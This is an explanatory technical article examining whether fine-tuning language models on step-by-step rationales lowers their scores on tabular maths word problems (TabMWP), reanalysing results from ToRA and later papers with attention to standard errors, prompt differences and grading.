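# Does fine-tuning on step-by-step rationales harm language models on other tasks? The evidence from tabular word problems

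## What is rationale fine-tuning, and how is harm to other tasks measured?

Rationale fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce step-by-step solutions, written in ordinary language, to a set of problems. Researchers call each solution a rationale, or a chain of thought (CoT). The method usually raises scores on new problems of the same kind, and it has become a common step in building models that do maths.

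The side effects of rationale fine-tuning on other problems are less well understood. *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a paper on teaching openly available models to solve maths problems with the help of code, reported that models trained on rationales could score lower on maths problems about tables than they did before the training. To judge such a result, we need to know what the training changes in a model and which scores to compare to detect harm.

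### From predicting text to imitating solutions

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. This stage is pretraining. The training drives down a quantity called the loss, which *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives as

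$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretrain}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so tokens that were assigned low probabilities add the most.

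A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A pretrained model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a model trained to follow instructions would answer that the capital is Paris.

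Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces the second kind of behaviour. Developers assemble pairs of prompts and responses and continue training with nearly the same loss, except that only the tokens of the response count. For a response of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{response}} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) presents both losses and restricts the second to the response with a mask, a row of ones and zeros that excludes the user's words, the system's instructions and any tool output. The model still reads the masked tokens but is not trained to predict them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), including the prompt in the loss would waste training signal and could lead the model to memorise prompts.

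In rationale fine-tuning, the response is a rationale followed by its answer. The loss covers every token of the rationale, so a choice of wording there counts as much as a digit of the final answer. The loss also compares the model's predictions with only one fixed text. It does not reward a different but equally correct solution, because it has no term for correctness.

The training loss also has no term for performance on other tasks, so a falling loss is poor evidence that the model has improved in general. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, trained models on rationales from either DeepSeek-R1-0528 or gpt-oss-120b. The DeepSeek rationales gave a much lower training loss but significantly worse results on reasoning tests. Measuring what fine-tuning did to a model's other abilities therefore requires separate tests.

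Such tests compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, meaning the model as it was before the fine-tuning being tested. The base model may have had only pretraining, or it may also have had instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on a broad mix of requests and replies. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose models with only pretraining, arguing that earlier tuning makes it hard to tell which stage caused a change.

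### Where the rationales come from

People wrote the first large sets of rationales, including the solutions in two standard collections of maths problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Gou and colleagues used about 15,000 of these solutions for the plain rationale-trained models in their comparison.

A stronger model can write the rationales instead. Ren and colleagues had Qwen3-32B solve maths problems several times each, used an automatic checker to discard solutions with wrong final answers, and kept 20,480 examples. Such a filter checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step can pass.

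The remaining source is the model being trained, or an earlier version of it. The developer samples many attempts at each problem and keeps the correct ones, which is called rejection sampling. According to Lambert, DeepSeek did this on a large scale for its R1 model. The company sampled and filtered the output of a version that had already been through reinforcement learning (training on the model's own attempts, with a reward for correct answers), and built a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. Developers can also combine sources. For solutions that include code, Gou and colleagues sampled 64 attempts per question from partly trained models, kept the valid ones, and had a stronger model finish some of the attempts that had gone wrong halfway.

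Rationales vary in length as well as authorship. A textbook solution to a school problem may take fifty words. The rationales that Ren and colleagues collected could run to 16,384 tokens, because they include the exploring and checking that the teacher model did before it settled on an answer.

### The TabMWP problems

The test at the centre of the dispute is TabMWP (Tabular Math Word Problems). Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Prompt Learning via Policy Gradient for Semi-Structured Mathematical Reasoning*, built it from problems on IXL, an online learning site for schools. A script extracted each problem's table, question, answer and worked solution. Human experts then removed problems that didn't require the table or needed only a lookup.

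The remaining 38,431 problems cover grades 1 to 8 and use 37,644 different tables. The tables are small, with an average of 5.9 rows, 2.2 columns and 12.9 cells, and the largest has 54 cells. In 74.7% of the problems, the solver has to produce a number ("free-text" questions), and in the other 25.3% the solver picks from a list of options. The solutions average 49.5 words. Lu and colleagues used 23,059 problems for training and split the rest evenly between development and testing.

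Each table is available as a screenshot of the original page, as plain text, and as a structured spreadsheet that a program can query. Lu and colleagues fed language models the plain text version, which puts each row on a new line and separates columns with vertical bars.

One of the problems concerns a shop that sells beads by weight.

| Kind of bead | Price per kilogram (dollars) |
|---|---|
| square | 2.97 |
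| oval | 3.41 |
| flower-shaped | 2.18 |
| star-shaped | 1.95 |
| heart-shaped | 1.52 |
| spherical | 3.42 |
| rectangular | 1.97 |

A customer called Tracy buys 5 kg of spherical beads, 4 kg of star-shaped and 3 kg of flower-shaped, and the solver must work out what she spends. An ordinary word problem would include the prices in the text, but here the text contains only the weights. Before doing any arithmetic, the solver has to match the name of each bead to a row in the table, take the price from that row, and ignore four other prices. A lookup error makes the answer wrong even when every multiplication is right. For example, the oval and spherical prices differ by one cent, and a solver who uses the oval price for the spherical beads gets 31.39 dollars instead of 31.44.

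Other problems require a different kind of lookup. In one, the table lists sales of tuna and egg salad sandwiches at five shops, and the solver has to total the row for each of two shops and say which sold fewer sandwiches.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the problems depend on their tables by hiding parts of the input from GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models. On 1,000 development problems, without answer options, GPT-3 got 58.9% right when it had both the table and the question, 7.0% with the question alone, and 6.1% with the table alone. So a high score on TabMWP requires reading the table, but the score doesn't distinguish lookup errors from arithmetic errors. People recruited online scored 90.2% on the test problems.

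### One problem in three formats

Gou and colleagues distinguish three formats in which a model can work out an answer. The bead problem fits all of them.

In a **rationale**, the whole solution is in words and figures:

> The spherical beads cost 5 × 3.42 = 17.10 dollars. The star-shaped beads cost 4 × 1.95 = 7.80 dollars. The flower-shaped beads cost 3 × 2.18 = 6.54 dollars. Tracy spends 17.10 + 7.80 + 6.54 = 31.44 dollars in total.

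The model generates every digit here, including the products and the sum, the same way it generates words, without using a calculator.

In **program-based reasoning**, the model writes code, an interpreter runs it, and the result is the answer:

```python
price = {"spherical": 3.42, "star": 1.95, "flower": 2.18}
weight = {"spherical": 5, "star": 4, "flower": 3}
total = sum(weight[k] * price[k] for k in weight)
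print(round(total, 2))
```

The interpreter prints 31.44. It does the multiplication and addition, but the model still does most of the lookup, since it had to copy 3.42 from the right row. The model could instead have copied the entire table into the program and let the code select rows by name. The interpreter would then do part of the lookup too, but the model would still have to name the rows correctly.

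**Tool-integrated reasoning** alternates between the two. The model begins in words, writes some code when a calculation comes up, reads the result, and goes on:

> Each cost is a weight times a price per kilogram. The rows needed are spherical, star-shaped and flower-shaped.

```python
costs = [5 * 3.42, 4 * 1.95, 3 * 2.18]
print([round(c, 2) for c in costs], round(sum(costs), 2))
```

```output
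[17.1, 7.8, 6.54] 31.44
```

> The three costs add up to 31.44, so Tracy spends 31.44 dollars.

The bead problem needs only one round. On a harder problem, the model can write a second program after seeing an error message or an implausible result. Gou and colleagues say that words suit planning and interpreting a question, while code suits exact calculation.

The formats also differ in what fine-tuning trains the model to predict. With a rationale, the figure 17.10 is part of the target text, so the loss penalizes the model for assigning it a low probability. Gou and colleagues' loss for tool-integrated solutions includes only the words and the code as targets. The model receives the interpreter's output as context for its next passage, so it is never trained to predict the result of a calculation before the interpreter has supplied it.

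### What counts as harm

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on one kind of problem and then tests it on another kind, absent from the fine-tuning data. Researchers call the second kind out-of-distribution (OOD), as opposed to in-domain. The natural measure of the side effect is a subtraction on the same test:

$$\Delta = \text{score of the fine-tuned model} - \text{score of its base model}$$

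Harm means that $\Delta$ is below zero by more than chance would explain. If $\Delta$ is about zero, the training has failed to transfer but has not lowered performance on that test. If $\Delta$ is positive, the training has improved performance, even if another method would have improved it more. These three results are often confused in published arguments about fine-tuning, and "training on rationales does not generalise" could describe any of them.

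Real results show all three. The table below gives the percentage correct on a programming test (LiveCodeBench) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA-Diamond) after fine-tuning on maths alone. Every base model in the table had only been pretrained. The science result comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | Base model | Target texts | Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Δ | Outcome |
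|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | NuminaMath solutions | LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 20.4 | −17.1 | harm |
| Ren and colleagues | InternLM2.5-20B-Base | short solution summaries | LiveCodeBench | 17.6 | 17.9 | +0.3 | no transfer |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | rationales from Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | +13.3 | gain |

Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning, and that version scored 57.7 on the science test. Comparing only the two trained models would show rationale fine-tuning 1.8 points behind, even though it had raised the base model's score by 13.3 points.

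How close to zero a change in score must be to count as "about zero" depends on the number of test problems. If a model gets half of 1,000 problems right, the standard error of its score is about 1.6 points, so a drop of one or two points on a test of that size is weak evidence of a real decline.

Ren and colleagues make a related distinction between retention, whether a model keeps the abilities it had, and acquisition, whether it gains ability in fields it did not train on. Harm is a failure of retention. A model can gain some abilities while losing others, for example if it learns some science from its maths training but gets worse at following instructions.

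Some researchers prefer a relative measure. Huan and colleagues divide each change by the base score, average the results over a group of tests, and then divide by the same average for maths:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

This Transferability Index divides the average improvement on other tasks by the improvement in maths, and a value below zero means that scores on other tasks fell on average. The index can become very large when the improvement in maths is small. Two of the paper's rationale-trained models scored within about a point of each other on average across the non-maths reasoning tests, yet one received an index of 68.6 and the other 741.5, mainly because the second had improved so little at maths. Averaging can also hide a loss. Both models did worse than their base model on LiveCodeBench, but both indices are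 positive because of a very large gain on a single planning test, where the base model had scored 10.7%. Reporting the difference between the trained model's score and the base model's on each test avoids both problems.

The measure is still only as accurate as the base score it uses. Ren and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B-Base at 77.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while Huan and colleagues measured the same model on the same test at 60.4%. Each team has its own test set-up, so subtracting one paper's base score from another's fine-tuned score means very little. An error in the base score can even reverse the sign of the result. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had reported base scores well below the models' official or standardised results. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than its base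 model once the base model was measured fairly.

### Testing with and without examples

In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains the problem and perhaps an instruction to reason step by step. In few-shot testing, the prompt starts with a few solved examples, and the model can follow their pattern without any change to its parameters. On TabMWP, Lu and colleagues got 57.6% from GPT-3 with only an instruction to reason in steps and 62.9% with two solved examples. The choice of examples also mattered, as three random draws gave scores between 59.9% and 65.4%.

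A fine-tuned model has already learned a format in training, so it usually doesn't need examples in the prompt. Experimenters therefore often test the fine-tuned model with no examples (zero-shot) and the base model with a few (few-shot). Gou and colleagues did this when they compared LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, with versions of it that had undergone plain fine-tuning on rationales.

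Including worked examples in the prompt can change the base score, because without them a pretrained model may continue the question instead of answering it, or may put its answer outside the text that the grading program checks. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common grading software missed misplaced answers even from instruction-tuned models. Examples do not always produce the best score, however. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five maths tests. The model averaged 23.8% with four worked examples, 38.2% with the bare question, and 0.0% with the question inside a template written for another model.

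## What did the first experiment on tabular word problems find?

The first evidence on tables was a by-product of a September 2023 study by Gou and colleagues, who were testing their tool-using models and needed ordinary rationale-trained models for comparison. Their base models were LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B) that had only been pretrained. They tested these and several fine-tuned versions on ten sets of maths problems. GSM8K and MATH were in-domain. The other eight sets were out-of-distribution, and one was a sample of 1,000 problems from TabMWP.

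They claim, as one of their main results, that "rationale-based fine-tuning negatively affects out-of-distribution generalization", and they support this with one example. WizardMath-70B, which another team had built from LLaMA-2 70B, scored 49.8% on TabMWP, while LLaMA-2 70B scored 57.5%. Their own tool-using model of the same size scored higher than LLaMA-2 70B.

The full results are less uniform than the example. They cover three rationale-trained models at each size: LLaMA-2 after plain SFT on the GSM8K and MATH solutions, WizardMath, and Platypus-2. The table gives the percentage correct on TabMWP, with the change from the base model in brackets.

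| Size | Base model | Plain SFT | WizardMath | Platypus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.1 | 27.8 (−3.3) | 38.1 (+7.0) | 26.5 (−4.6) |
| 13B | 39.5 | 35.8 (−3.7) | 46.7 (+7.2) | 45.3 (+5.8) |
| 70B | 57.5 | 53.0 (−4.5) | 49.8 (−7.7) | 47.3 (−10.2) |

Plain SFT lowered the score at every model size. WizardMath's score rose about seven points at 7B and 13B but fell nearly eight at 70B, the size used in the paper's example. Platypus-2's score fell at 7B and 70B but rose at 13B.

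The losses may not all have the same cause. From 13B to 70B, the base model's score rises by 18.0 points and the plain SFT model's by 17.2, so plain SFT stays about four points below the base model. WizardMath's score rises by only 3.1 points and Platypus-2's by 2.0, so those two models benefit little on tables from a base model more than five times as large.

### What the three models learned from

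Plain SFT is the cleanest test of rationale imitation, because the GSM8K and MATH solutions were its only training data.

WizardMath's training was much more complicated. According to *WizardMath* (2023), an early version of the chat model WizardLM 70B generated about 15,000 new solutions to the GSM8K and MATH problems. The team kept the solutions with correct answers, added 1,500 general conversations to help WizardMath follow varied instructions, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on the mixture.

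Reinforcement learning came next. The team had language models rewrite the training problems over eight rounds, some into easier versions and some into harder ones, until 15,000 problems had become 96,000. WizardMath then practised on these problems, and each attempt earned a reward

$$r = r^I \cdot r^A$$

where $r^I$ is a score for the quality of the rewritten problem and $r^A$ is a score for the solution. Two separately trained models supplied the scores. The one that judged solutions had learned from ChatGPT's verdicts on individual steps, so the reward depended on how sound each step looked and not only on the final answer. Because the two scores multiply, a good solution to a badly posed problem earned little.

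Gou and colleagues tested only the finished model, so its gains at 7B and 13B and its loss at 70B could come from the reinforcement learning or from the much wider range of problems. The paper's chosen example therefore provides rather little evidence about the effects of imitating rationales.

Platypus-2 also differs from plain SFT in its training data. Lee, Hunter and Ruiz (2023) assembled about 25,000 questions from 11 public collections for *Platypus*. The core is MATH with expanded step-by-step solutions, and the rest includes university science problems, multiple-choice logic questions, programming exercises and some general conversation. GSM8K is not on the list, so it is arguably an unseen test for this model.

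Lee and colleagues also used a lighter training method, LoRA, which freezes the model's existing parameters and trains small matrices added to each layer. These matrices amounted to 0.27% of the parameters at 13B and 0.2% at 70B. They chose LoRA partly to preserve what the model had learned in pretraining. Yet Platypus-2 70B had the largest drop on TabMWP of all nine models, so training so few parameters did not prevent the loss here.

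It is unclear which Platypus model this was. Gou and colleagues describe it as the top model on a public leaderboard. In the August 2023 ranking that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the top model was Platypus2-70B-instruct, one of several they made by merging Platypus with other teams' fine-tuned models. The unmerged Platypus2-70B was fifteenth. The label in the results table suggests the unmerged model. If it was the merged one, some of the change from LLaMA-2 came from another team's training.

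A fourth kind of model, fine-tuned on rejection-sampled solutions without reinforcement learning, would have helped separate these influences. Gou and colleagues list such models at all three LLaMA-2 sizes but give only their GSM8K scores.

### Which changes are larger than chance?

A different thousand problems would have given slightly different scores. The standard error of a single score, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates it, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a model that answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ problems correctly. To compare models A and B, the simplest method treats their scores as independent and adds the two variances:

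$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

For WizardMath-70B and its base model, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.498 \times 0.502 + 0.575 \times 0.425}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The other eight comparisons give between 2.0 and 2.2. By convention, a difference of about two standard errors, here a little over four points, is the least that counts as evidence of a real change. The next table expresses each change on TabMWP as a multiple of its standard error.

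| Size | Plain SFT | WizardMath | Platypus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −1.6 | +3.3 | −2.3 |
| 13B | −1.7 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| 70B | −2.0 | −3.5 | −4.6 |

Only the drops for WizardMath-70B and Platypus-2 70B clearly exceed chance. The drop for plain SFT is right at the conventional threshold of two standard errors at 70B, and below it at 7B and 13B. Platypus-2 7B slightly exceeds the threshold, but it is one of nine comparisons. If fine-tuning had no effect, nine independent comparisons would still have about a 37% chance of producing at least one gap of two standard errors.

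This fits poorly with the paper's claim, because the model that isolates rationale imitation shows only weak drops, while the clear drops occur in the models that combine it with other things.

The three plain SFT drops are stronger evidence together than separately. They average 3.8 points, about three times the standard error of 1.2 points that the average would have if the comparisons were independent. They are not quite independent, because all three model sizes were tested on the same 1,000 problems, and a sample that happened to suit the base models would have made all three drops larger. A small, consistent loss is still the more likely explanation.

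The calculation so far also ignores something that works in the claim's favour. Each fine-tuned model answered the same problems as its base model, so a hard sample lowers both scores and partly cancels out in the subtraction. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out, a given gap is more significant when both models take the same exam. Let $b$ be the fraction of problems that only the base model solves and $c$ the fraction that only the fine-tuned model solves. The paired standard error is then

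$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Plain SFT at 7B solved 33 fewer problems than its base model. The strength of this evidence depends on how many problems only one of the two models solved. If plain SFT failed 83 problems that the base model had solved, and solved 50 that the base model had failed, the drop would be 2.9 times its standard error of 1.1 points, which is good evidence. If the numbers were 183 and 150, the net loss would be the same, but the drop would be only 1.8 times its standard error of 1.8 points.

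The published totals fit either case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that papers comparing models report paired standard errors and the correlation between scores. Those figures would have distinguished the two cases. Microsoft released the outputs of two of the tool-using models, ToRA-Code-34B and ToRA-70B, but a paired test requires the answers of the base and rationale-trained models.

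Using all 7,686 problems in the TabMWP test set would also have cut the unpaired standard error to about 0.8 points. If the drops from plain SFT had stayed the same size, they would then have been at least four standard errors from zero.

None of these figures covers variation from other sources. Retraining the same model with the examples in a different order might change its score by a point or more, and the results table has only one score per model. Differences in test set-up can matter even more. Gou and colleagues measured LLaMA-2 13B at 24.3% on GSM8K, while *WizardMath* lists 28.7% for the same model. That 4.4-point gap is larger than the average loss from plain SFT on tables.

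### Are tables special?

If rationale fine-tuning specifically damaged the reading of tables, scores on unseen problems without tables should not fall. The results include four tests of such problems. GSM-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with very large numbers substituted in, so someone with 30 lollipops may eat 8,714,250 of them. SVAMP and ASDiv are collections of short school problems. The MAWPS score is an average over four sets of simple problems, such as finding how many puppies a dog had before its owner gave some away. The table shows how scores on these four tests, GSM8K and MATH changed from the base model, in percentage points.

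| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT 7B | +28.0 | +3.1 | +8.3 | −6.1 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Plain SFT 13B | +26.8 | +2.9 | +8.7 | +3.2 | +2.3 | +4.6 |
| Plain SFT 70B | +11.5 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −9.6 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| WizardMath 7B | +41.6 | +6.6 | +12.8 | +19.3 | +8.4 | +12.8 |
| WizardMath 13B | +39.6 | +7.7 | +14.8 | +21.2 | +9.5 | +9.3 |
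| WizardMath 70B | +23.8 | +8.3 | +14.3 | +6.4 | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Platypus-2 7B | +1.1 | +1.3 | +0.8 | −1.3 | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| Platypus-2 13B | −0.6 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +7.6 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Platypus-2 70B | −11.9 | +0.6 | −11.4 | +0.7 | −3.3 | −1.3 |

Plain SFT raised the 7B model's GSM8K score from 13.3% to 41.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice at the type of test, since *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that gaps between base and fine-tuned models largely vanish once both are familiar with the task. MATH scores improved slightly at every model size. GSM-Hard scores rose with GSM8K scores, as expected, because the two tests use the same problems with different numbers.

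TabMWP is the only unseen test on which plain SFT lowered the score at all three model sizes. At 13B, it is the only one of the five tests where the score fell. That result is the paper's best evidence for a problem specific to tables, but the drop is 3.7 points, well within what chance could produce.

The 70B results are evidence against a problem specific to tables. Plain SFT lowered accuracy on SVAMP, MAWPS and ASDiv by more than the 4.5 points it lost on TabMWP. These drops are also clearer statistically. By the same unpaired method, the SVAMP drop is 4.7 standard errors and the ASDiv drop is 3.6. On MAWPS, which has some of the easiest problems in the comparison, the model's error rate doubled from 7.6% to 15.2%.

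Platypus-2 70B similarly fell by about as much on GSM8K and GSM-Hard as on TabMWP, so its large drop on tables looks like part of a wider decline on school word problems. But Lee and colleagues report that their 70B model scored markedly higher than its base model on tests of science questions and truthfulness.

WizardMath-70B had mixed results. Compared with its base model, it scored much higher on GSM-Hard, moderately higher on SVAMP, about the same on ASDiv, and lower on TabMWP and MAWPS. Its average over the five unseen columns, with MAWPS counted once, was 1.4 points higher than the base model's, although the paper uses it as its example of harm to out-of-distribution performance. For plain SFT, the same average fell by 1.1 points at 7B, rose by 3.0 at 13B, and fell by 4.7 at 70B.

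It is also unclear how far these tests are out-of-distribution. *MuggleMath* (2023) describes a model trained on enlarged sets of GSM8K and MATH problems and solutions, and tests it on the same five unseen sets, including TabMWP. The paper reports that the model beat both its base model and a plain SFT version on these sets, and suggests that this is because they resemble GSM8K. This is another rationale-trained model that did not get worse at table problems. The paper is less useful as a check on the earlier measurements, because its WizardMath scores match the 7B scores from Gou and colleagues to the decimal on all five sets and were probably copied.

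The MAWPS results also hint that some of the losses may come from the lack of worked examples in the prompt. On these very easy problems, the 70B plain SFT and WizardMath models were tested without worked examples and scored 7.6 and 6.2 points below the base model. The 70B Platypus-2 model was tested with worked examples, as the base model was, and scored 1.3 points below it.

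## Is the drop real, or an effect of how the models were tested?

Gou and colleagues gave worked examples to the base models but not to plain SFT or WizardMath, so most of their comparisons changed the prompt as well as the training.

Let $B_0$ be the base model's score without examples, $B_k$ its score with $k$ examples, and $F_0$ the fine-tuned model's score without examples. The published gap is the sum of two effects:

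$$F_0 - B_k = (F_0 - B_0) - (B_k - B_0)$$

The first bracket is the effect of training when neither model has examples. The second is how much the examples help the base model. If they help enough, a fine-tuned model can score higher than its base model when neither has examples, yet score lower in the published table.

The ToRA paper does not give $B_0$ for LLaMA-2. Two examples raised GPT-3's TabMWP score by 5.3 points, which gives a rough idea of the size of the second bracket. If LLaMA-2 gained as much, the losses from plain SFT at the three sizes would become gains of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.8 points.

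Platypus-2 is the only rationale-trained model in the paper tested with the same kind of prompt as its base model, and its 70B version had the largest drop on tables. A difference in prompts can't explain that drop, but it could explain all three drops from plain SFT and perhaps the one for WizardMath-70B.

### Which examples did the base models see?

The ToRA paper does not state which worked examples came before the TabMWP problems, but public evaluation code suggests they were the ones written for GSM8K, which the code loads when the test is TabMWP. The code's prompt template for WizardMath has no examples and its template for Platypus does, as in the paper. This version of the code also has templates for models released later, so the 2023 runs may have used something different.

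If the 2023 runs did use the GSM8K examples, the base models' prompts contained no solved table problems. The examples would have shown how to set out a solution and where to put the answer, but not how to find the right row in a table. The base models would therefore have had help with format that plain SFT and WizardMath did not have in their prompts. But examples with tables might have raised the base scores further. In that case, the published base scores are too low, and the gap between the fine-tuned models and the base models' best performance is wider than the published one.

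Lu and colleagues warn that GPT-3's accuracy with a few examples in its prompt "can degrade to near chance" when those examples are badly chosen. They expect the problem to be worse on TabMWP than on ordinary word problems because its questions and table layouts vary so much. For instance, two examples about adding up rows may help little with a question about reading a stem-and-leaf plot.

"Dynamic Prompt Learning via Policy Gradient for Semi-structured Mathematical Reasoning" trained a small network to choose better examples for GPT-3's prompts. For each problem, the network picked two examples from a pool of 20, GPT-3 answered, and the network received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. GPT-3's score rose to 68.2% with no change to its parameters, 5.3 points above the best other method tested. Plain SFT's average loss in the ToRA paper was 3.8 points, so choosing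 different examples for the base model could have erased that loss or doubled it.

### Can the grader recognise the answer?

The answer to a multiple-choice problem in TabMWP is usually a word or phrase, such as "Sandwich City" in the problem about sandwich shops, while every answer in GSM8K is a number. A model that has just learned to imitate GSM8K solutions might add up both rows, find that 15 is less than 24, and answer "15" instead of naming the shop.

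Graders treat answers to multiple-choice questions differently. Lu and colleagues compare the model's output with the options and choose the most similar one, so even a garbled answer counts as a choice. Random guessing gets about 40% of these questions right. Gou and colleagues adapted a grader made for MATH and checked it by hand on MATH problems, where the answer is rarely text such as a shop's name.

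A small number of marking errors could produce the losses from plain SFT. The average loss of 3.8 points is 38 problems out of 1,000, equal to 15% of the multiple-choice questions if the sample had the usual share of them.

GPT-4's scores suggest that the test set-up lowered the results for rationales somewhat. In the ToRA paper, GPT-4 scored 67.1% on TabMWP when it wrote rationales. In another test of the same format, with eight worked examples, it scored 90.8% (88.5% on numerical questions and 97.5% on multiple choice). A grader that rejected every multiple-choice answer would have reduced that score to 66.1%, close to the ToRA figure. But the same calculation for ChatGPT gives 58.6%, while the ToRA paper reports 69.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation. The examples and model versions may also have differed. Whatever the cause, the 24-point gap between GPT-4's two scores is more than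 twice the largest loss that the ToRA paper attributes to fine-tuning.

Scores in this field often differ between test set-ups, though the gaps are usually smaller than this one. The documentation for *math evaluation harness*, a toolkit that the ToRA project used, reports differences of more than 5% between testing frameworks. *MathEval*, a benchmark that combines 22 datasets, describes extracting and comparing answers as a continuing challenge, and it adapts the prompt to each model and dataset.

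### A test with both base scores

The closest recent experiment, in *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), reports the base models' results both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Wang and Zhang fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on rationales that a larger model, LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote for the GSM8K training problems. TabMWP was one of the unseen tests. The prompts for the fine-tuned models contained no worked examples, only an instruction to think step by step.

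The table gives the percentage correct on TabMWP. The last two columns subtract each base score from the fine-tuned score.

| Base model | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Rationale-trained | Change from zero-shot | Change from few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 55.0 | 46.4 | +6.9 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.2 | 70.4 | 53.3 | −7.9 | −17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.3 | 70.3 | 64.0 | −2.3 | −6.3 |
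| Qwen3-8B | 57.2 | 73.9 | 69.7 | +12.5 | −4.2 |

After fine-tuning, all four models score below their base models' few-shot results, by an average of 9.1 points. Only two score below their base models' zero-shot results, and the average change across all four is a gain of 2.3 points. Anyone who used only the few-shot scores, as the ToRA paper did, would conclude that rationale fine-tuning always hurts performance on table problems.

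The same pattern appears on the other unseen tests. Wang and Zhang tested each model on five sets, TabMWP, SVAMP, ASDiv, MAWPS and GSM-Hard. All 20 results are lower than the base models' few-shot scores, but 14 are higher than their zero-shot scores.

The prompts match in the zero-shot comparison, but it may still be unfair because some of the base scores are implausibly low. Qwen3-8B got 57.1% on the very easy MAWPS problems without examples and 96.6% with them. A model that solves 90% of GSM8K with examples can surely do the arithmetic in MAWPS. The grader probably missed many of its answers, or its responses ran out of space before they reached one. Fine-tuning on short, regular solutions would fix either problem and raise the score even if the model had learned no maths. This may explain some of Qwen3-8B's 12.5-point gain on tables.

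Qwen2.5-7B therefore shows the most convincing loss, scoring 7.9 points below even its zero-shot base score. With 1,000 test problems, that loss would be about 3.6 standard errors, while the 2.3-point loss for Qwen3-4B would be only 1.1.

Multiple-choice answers are a problem here too, because Wang and Zhang count a response as correct if its "final numerical answer" matches the reference, and it isn't clear how they grade an answer like "Sandwich City". The highest TabMWP score in the paper's tables is 74.3%, just below the 74.7% of TabMWP problems that have numerical answers. This is consistent with the grader rejecting every answer in words, though it could be a coincidence. If the grader did reject them, the scores measure only the numerical questions, so a failure to name the right option could not explain why Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 94% of those questions correct with examples to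 71% after training.

### Losses on the training task itself

The ToRA paper's claim is about out-of-distribution problems, so it matters whether the same models did well on GSM8K, the task they were trained on.

| Base model | Base, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | Rationale-trained | Change from zero-shot | Change from few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 77.5 | 80.5 | +17.6 | +3.0 |
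| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 90.1 | 77.6 | +5.0 | −12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.7 | 84.8 | 87.2 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 90.0 | 87.3 | +17.2 | −2.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest loss on tables, also scored 12.5 points lower on GSM8K after fine-tuning than it had with few-shot prompting before fine-tuning. Because it did worse even on familiar problems, its loss on tables looks more like the result of training data that suited this model poorly than a failure to generalise.

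A second experiment in the same paper supports this reading. When Wang and Zhang replaced the LLaMA teacher with DeepSeek-R1 and trained on GSM8K again, Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.3% on GSM8K, almost ten points more than before. LLaMA-3.1-8B gained only 0.9 points. So most of the in-domain loss for Qwen2.5-7B depended on which model wrote the rationales. The paper does not report TabMWP scores with the new teacher, so we can't tell whether the loss on tables shrank as well.

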